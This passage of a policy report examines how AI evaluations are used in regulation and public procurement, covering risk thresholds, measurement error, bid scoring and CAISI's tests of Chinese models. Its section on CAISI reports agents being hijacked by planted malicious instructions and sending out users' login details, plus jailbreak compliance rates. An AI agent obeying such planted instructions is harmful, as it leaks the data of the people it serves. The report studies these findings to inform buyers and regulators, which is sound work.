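Lawyers disagree about whether the Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission may be able to penalise a company for evaluating a released model badly, but not for harm it causes while evaluating an unreleased one. The inquiries have not yet produced a ruling on what counts as a valid or state-of-the-art evaluation, so companies have to interpret those terms themselves.

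### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Companies that follow the Code also set their own risk thresholds. In a template framework by METR (2025), the company defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, lists the safeguards each tier requires and explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

US state laws take a similar approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but doesn't specify a test that models must pass. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on developers' own frameworks.

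Two frameworks from spring 2025 set different thresholds for the same danger: a model that helps people with little training make a biological weapon.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | High | CBRN-3 |
| Who receives the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
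| What they could do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deploy them |
| How much the model helps | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Significantly" |

A model that helped novices to grow a dangerous virus but not to spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's. OpenAI compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline, which makes them seem more helpful than a comparison with today's AI-assisted search would. Each company chooses its tests and judges whether the results amount to "meaningful" or "significant" help, rather than setting a threshold score.

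A company may also apply stricter safeguards before it has established that its model has crossed the threshold for them, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent in 2025. This caution was sensible, but it means a regulator can't treat a model's tier as a measurement of how dangerous the model is. If one company puts its model in a higher tier than a rival's, the model may be more dangerous, or the company may have a lower threshold, more thorough testers or less tolerance for doubt.

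### When a score is close to the cutoff

A regulator could avoid some of this by setting one cutoff for everyone, but chance could still put a model on the wrong side of it. Suppose extra safety duties apply to any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the standard error is 5 percentage points. A model with a true score of 46% is 0.8 standard errors below the cutoff. If errors follow a normal distribution, it will score 50% or more about 21% of the time. A model with a true score of 54% will fall below the cutoff equally often.

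The two errors harm different people. When the 46% model crosses the cutoff, its developer pays for safeguards the rule wasn't meant to require, and customers may have to wait for the product. When the 54% model stays below it, the public bears an unnoticed risk. The reverse is true when the cutoff is a minimum quality standard. Residents get bad advice if a poor benefits chatbot passes by chance, and the vendor loses the sale if a good one fails by chance.

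A regulator can protect the public by adding a safety margin, for example by applying the duties from a measured score of 42%:

| True score | Chance that the duties apply with a cutoff of 50% | Chance with a cutoff of 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 21% | 79% |
| 54% | 79% | 99% |

The lower cutoff almost never misses the more dangerous model, but it usually flags the less dangerous one too. The margin shifts most of the burden of errors from the public to developers, which may be right for biological weapons but excessive for a minor harm.

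Only a more precise test reduces both errors. A test of about 100 questions would have a standard error of 5 points near the cutoff. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the 46% model would cross the 50% cutoff only about 5% of the time.

Adding questions doesn't help if the developer has done a poor job of elicitation. Suppose weak prompts lower the 54% model's average score to 42%. It then has about a 5% chance of reaching the cutoff on the 100-question test and less than one chance in a thousand on the longer test, so the extra questions make the wrong result more likely. Retesting creates another loophole. If the rules let a developer test a model three times, with fresh questions each time, and submit the lowest score, the 54% model would have a 51% chance of avoiding the duties even when fully elicited. A law that sets a threshold therefore also needs rules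 about elicitation and the number of attempts.

### One required test or many methods?

In its comments on NIST's draft testing standard, TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, praised the draft for helping organisations to design suitable methods "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It argued that organisations need flexibility because AI systems and their risks keep changing.

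TechNet also wanted results to be comparable. It asked NIST for a library of precisely defined metrics so that customers could meaningfully compare vendors, but it would let each organisation choose the metrics that suit it. The library would probably help a buyer whose vendors chose the same metric, but it would do little if each vendor chose the metric that made its own product look best.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by 17 other civil-society groups, is more supportive of requirements. It asks NIST to make testing for discrimination an explicit part of evaluation in fields such as housing and employment. Evaluators would check whether a system answers identical requests from different groups differently, and whether its results disadvantage some groups.

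For high-stakes uses, the groups recommend human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside benchmarks, rather than a single test. The Alliance had tested how language models recommend houses to buyers, and its staff found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

The main arguments for a mandated test are that no company can choose the test on which it looks safest, and that a regulator with few specialists can still compare the results. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) add in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that technical standards get their authority from an agreed process among experts, whereas many AI evaluations are designed by the companies that sell AI. They argue that policymakers who treat such evaluations as standards hand authority over public questions to AI companies, at the expense of specialists in fields such as civil rights and privacy.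 This is a strong argument for public bodies to decide what evaluators must measure, but it doesn't show that one benchmark could measure it.

The main argument for varied methods is that any single test misses some problems, and developers will learn to do well on it. New York's median score rule, for example, can't detect bias among the top candidates, however carefully auditors apply it. Changing a test written into law can also take years, while models can outgrow a benchmark in months.

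Whether a regulator should require a common test or let developers choose their own evaluations depends on the regulator's goal. Deciding which models face extra duties requires a common test, because companies in the same position should get the same treatment. Searching for unknown dangers requires different methods and people who are free to follow up what they find. A regulator can do both by requiring a small common test and letting developers choose the rest of their evaluations.

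The EU already has most of the powers it would need for a common test. The AI Office can demand access to models, so it could run the test itself, with the same elicitation effort for each model and questions that developers haven't seen. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that the Office should also specify which models must take part and publish all the results in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for such audits.

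## Evaluations in public procurement

A regulator with access to every model can set one test for all of them, but a public buyer usually has to rely on whatever evidence vendors send. Suppose a county benefits office receives three bids. The first cites a general knowledge benchmark for the model the vendor licenses, the second includes a red-teaming report on last year's version of the product, and the third provides satisfaction ratings from a different county. The office has to compare the bids fairly, but none of this evidence describes the system its residents would use or how well that system handles SNAP cases.

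Public contracts rarely require vendors to supply better evaluation evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate makes up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% deal with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares don't measure how strong the clauses are, and a single clause requiring an acceptance test could be more useful than many general promises. But agencies may never ask about bias testing, and some of the contracts last a decade or more.

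### What US federal agencies have to ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued two memoranda on buying AI. In April 2025, M-25-22 set minimum requirements for AI purchases across the government, according to Lawfare. That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) added rules for large language models to carry out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI".

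The December memo has two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that it doesn't slant its answers towards a dogma, and that developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgments that users didn't ask for and can't readily see. The rules cover any language model that a federal agency buys, except for national security systems, but they don't bind counties.

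Federal agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report biased output. Only the cards are likely to contain test results, often benchmark scores. The memo that sets these requirements doesn't specify which benchmarks, so a vendor could supply all four items without any results on bias.

An agency that wants more information can ask the vendor for its bias tests and an explanation of how it ran them. The memo's example is paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a chatbot to argue for higher food stamp spending and then for lower spending, and check whether it helps equally with both. Agencies can also ask for scores on honesty, or on accuracy with ambiguous questions, and for details of any filters or instructions that a reseller has added. These details matter because federal agencies often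 buy models through resellers, whose changes can make the product behave differently from the model the developer tested.

Even the fuller set of evidence may not help an agency rank the bids. Suppose one vendor reports even-handed answers on 95% of 50 prompt pairs that it wrote itself, and another reports 88% on 400 pairs from a university. Both results may be enough for an agency that only needs to know whether each model is acceptable, but they don't show which model is less biased. Vought intends the disclosures mainly for checking compliance. Agencies may also use them to score bids if the solicitation includes relevant criteria, but they would then need to specify a common test.

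Lawfare fairly criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves, since nothing in it requires an outside test. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them, so Lawfare's claim that these contracts get a "free pass" is too strong. Some contracts will outlast the memo, which expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

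Federal agencies may soon have more outside evidence. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Under the agreement, CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models.

Britain's general procurement law focuses on how buyers compare bids. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies choose the "most advantageous" tender using criteria that are clear, measurable and specific. They must indicate how important each criterion is, for example by giving it a percentage. The Act has no equivalent of the two American principles and leaves each buyer to decide what evidence of an AI system's performance to request. A British council could therefore compare chatbots rigorously or very poorly, as long as it announced its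 criteria and followed them. The British government has also produced evidence that no vendor's model card can provide, through pilots of GOV.UK Chat that tested the complete service with members of the public.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

An agency that runs its own test can design it using the draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST published in August 2026. The framework has no fixed list of tests. Evaluators put a system through a set of *Events* and *Tools* to produce data on *Blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

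Marks (2026) lists the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. NIST's draft illustrates them with a constructed example, and the right-hand column here gives an invented example for the benefits office.

| Stage | At the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Staff agree that residents must get correct guidance, that case files must stay private and that caseworkers should save time |
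| Define and construct | They choose the Blocks, Events and Tools |
| Apply and measure | They run every bidder's system through the same Events |
| Synthesise and interrogate | They work out what the results support, and what they failed to test |

In the second stage, the office might settle on this plan:

| Block | Event | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of guidance | 200 unpublished SNAP cases | Answer key and two caseworkers |
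| Privacy of case files | Two days of red-teaming | Log of every record the chatbot opens |
| Time saved | Four-week pilot with caseworkers | Case records and a questionnaire |

An Event can supply data for more than one Block. For instance, the pilot might also expose wrong answers that the 200 cases missed. Starting from the objectives also makes gaps easier to see. If no Event includes a resident who writes in Spanish, the office can notice this before it signs a contract.

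Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, expects organisations to turn the framework into another checklist. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Marks therefore regards the framework's flexibility as part of its value. This flexibility suits an organisation assessing one system. In a tender, though, the office has to keep its Events fixed once bids arrive, because changing one after seeing the first results could favour one vendor. NIST invited procurement specialists to comment on the draft, and the comment period closed in October.

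### A test for one agency or for many

A tailored test is more relevant to the agency that built it, but other agencies can learn less from the results. Suppose a chatbot scores 72% on one county's test cases, many of which involve seasonal farm workers with irregular wages. A neighbouring county, where most applicants are retired, tests a rival chatbot on its own cases, and it scores 81%. Each score is useful to the county that ran the test, but the counties can learn almost nothing about which chatbot is better by comparing the two. Vendors also have to take a new test for every customer, and some may decide that a small county isn't worth the effort.

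Counties could share half of their cases and write the other half themselves. The shared half would let them compare results, while the local half would show how well each system works for their own residents. But the results from each half would be less precise, because each has only 100 cases. For a system that gets 80% of cases right, the standard error rises from 2.8 percentage points with all 200 cases to 4 with 100.

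Some American governments already share tenders through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the tender and negotiates a contract that others can join. This saves work, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many governments into the same terms. They may also rely on a test that used another state's benefit rules. Before joining such a contract, a state could run a short test on its own cases.

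Dividing a job into smaller parts may reduce the conflict. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that model leaderboards are not enough to govern AI in diplomacy, where even experts disagree about what counts as success. They propose testing bounded parts of the work and having people combine them. Reading a payslip is much the same task in every benefits office, so counties could share a test for it, but explaining local appeal procedures would need a local test. This approach works less well for a chatbot that talks directly to residents, because the chatbot has to combine the parts itself.

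### How criteria and weights change the winner

After giving every system the same test, the office has to combine the results. In this invented tender, it scores the systems offered in two bids on answer quality and on reliability, meaning how consistently they perform when staff repeat the same cases.

| | Quality | Reliability | Total with 70/30 weights | Total with 50/50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
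| Bid A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 75 |
| Bid B | 80 | 75 | 78.5 | 77.5 |

Bid A wins when quality counts for 70% of the total, and B wins when the two criteria count equally. They tie at 60%. Neither set of weights is wrong, so an official who had already seen the scores could choose the winner by choosing the weights. This is a good reason to publish the weights in advance. Both winning margins are only 2.5 points, so a few unlucky cases could reverse either result.

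The way a buyer scales the scores can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the office gives the best bid on each criterion 100 points and the worst bid zero. With weights of 70% for quality and 30% for reliability, A gets 70 points and B gets 30. Then a third vendor enters with a poor product that scores 40 for quality and 70 for reliability. Because the new bid is now the worst on quality, B's quality score rises from 0 to 80. B's total rises to 86 while A's stays at 70, so B wins even though the office has learned nothing new about A or B. Scoring each bid on a fixed scale prevents this.

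Weights also let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which isn't always acceptable. If the office requires a reliability score of at least 70, it will reject A whatever the weights. A minimum suits requirements such as keeping case files private, because excellent advice on income limits can't make up for a leak.

### Models that guess

Buyers can also change how bids rank by changing what counts as a good answer. When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can decline to answer or guess. Its guessing rate is the share of guesses among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

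A low rate doesn't by itself make a model the best choice, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The buyer also needs to know how many questions the model gets right. In this invented example, System P answers more questions correctly than System Q but guesses much more often.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 55% |
| Guessing rate on the rest | 60% | 10% |
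| Wrong answers | 18% | 4.5% |
| Questions declined | 12% | 40.5% |
| Score if wrong answers carry no penalty | 70 | 55 |
| Score if each wrong answer cancels three correct ones | 16 | 41.5 |

P is well ahead on accuracy but far behind under the stricter rule, and the two systems are almost level when one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. The office must therefore decide how much harm a wrong answer does. If the chatbot wrongly tells a resident that students can't get SNAP, the resident may never apply, but a resident whose question it declines can call a caseworker. Q's refusals do much more harm if nobody answers the phone.

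A benefits chatbot that looks up current rules may guess less often than its underlying model does in a general knowledge test. The office buying the chatbot could check this by leaving a crucial fact, such as household size, out of some cases in its own test and giving credit to systems that ask for it.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Buyers who can't run many tests themselves may turn to government evaluations. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. All seven are now out of date, but the evaluation is a good example of how to use such a report, because it combined several kinds of test. These are the main findings, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

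| Kind of test | Finding | Relevance to a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Low, since the chatbot does neither |
| Cost comparison | One US model cost 35% less for similar performance | Useful until prices or models change |
| Red-teaming of agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than leading US models | High if the chatbot reads uploaded documents |
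| Jailbreaks | With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | High for a public chatbot |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Low for questions about SNAP |

The official advice about CAISI's report on DeepSeek was contradictory. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's own disclaimer that including a model is not a claim that it is superior "on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called the results preliminary. A buyer would do better to follow the disclaimer, because CAISI tested the models on particular tasks, which did not include the buyer's own.

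News coverage can distort such findings further. MeriTalk reports that the DeepSeek models cost 35% more than the American one. But if the American model costs 35% less, the DeepSeek models cost about 54% more, or $100 for every $65 spent on the American model.

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, attacked the evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* as politics disguised as science. He objects that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models, which generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones. He is right that outsiders can't reproduce the private benchmarks, but publishing the questions would let developers train on them. His second objection is only partly right, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open. Still, a single model can't show how much of DeepSeek's weakness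 is common to open models.

Hartford's most useful point for buyers is that there are three ways to use DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to servers in China, an outside hosting company has its own privacy rules, and a buyer who downloads the model can keep all data on its own machines. The benefits office should treat these as three different systems. Hartford suggests running the model locally and confirming that it sends no data anywhere, but this check doesn't address the finding about planted instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent out users' login details through the tools they had been given, and an agent running on the office's own computers could do the same.

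Hartford also calls the report a policy document, meant to discourage people from using Chinese models and to protect American commercial and strategic interests. The centre's current mandate gives some basis for this suspicion. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, the mandate includes both evaluating foreign systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This gives the centre a reason to find fault with Chinese models, so it matters whether its methods limit its freedom to do so and whether others get similar results.

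CAISI's later reports are more reassuring on both counts. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had committed to in advance, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up. It put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its own paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, so CAISI and DeepSeek disagree less than the political language suggests.

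The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the remaining difference. On GPQA-Diamond, which DeepSeek also reported, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or PortBench may measure a skill that V4 Pro lacks. In either case, a vendor can look competitive to buyers by choosing which benchmarks to report.

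The cost finding also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted costs only for tasks that both models solved, but buyers also pay for failed attempts.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported mixed results for a model from another Chinese company. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It appeared to resist an automated search for new attacks longer than the other open models did, but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. The hijacking result is the most relevant to the benefits office, and it is much better than DeepSeek's in 2025. An office that rejected every Chinese model because of the earlier DeepSeek report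 would be judging GLM-5.2 on evidence about a different product.

Like CAISI, Britain's institute, UK AISI, found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. On longer ones, it found the model similar to the older Opus 4.5. These results support CAISI's estimate of the model's abilities, but not its findings on hijacking, which UK AISI didn't test.

Comparisons between CAISI's own reports need care as well. When it tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI warned that the scores for political narratives weren't directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had added questions. Kimi also agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese but 7% in English, so a library buying a chatbot for Chinese-speaking readers would need to test it in Chinese.

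Buyers can use such findings only if the government publishes them. In June 2026, after reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its research, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House, arguing that this research helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd, 2026). CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment in July. But an executive order in June had set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The National Security Agency's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, so a county benefits office is unlikely to see them.
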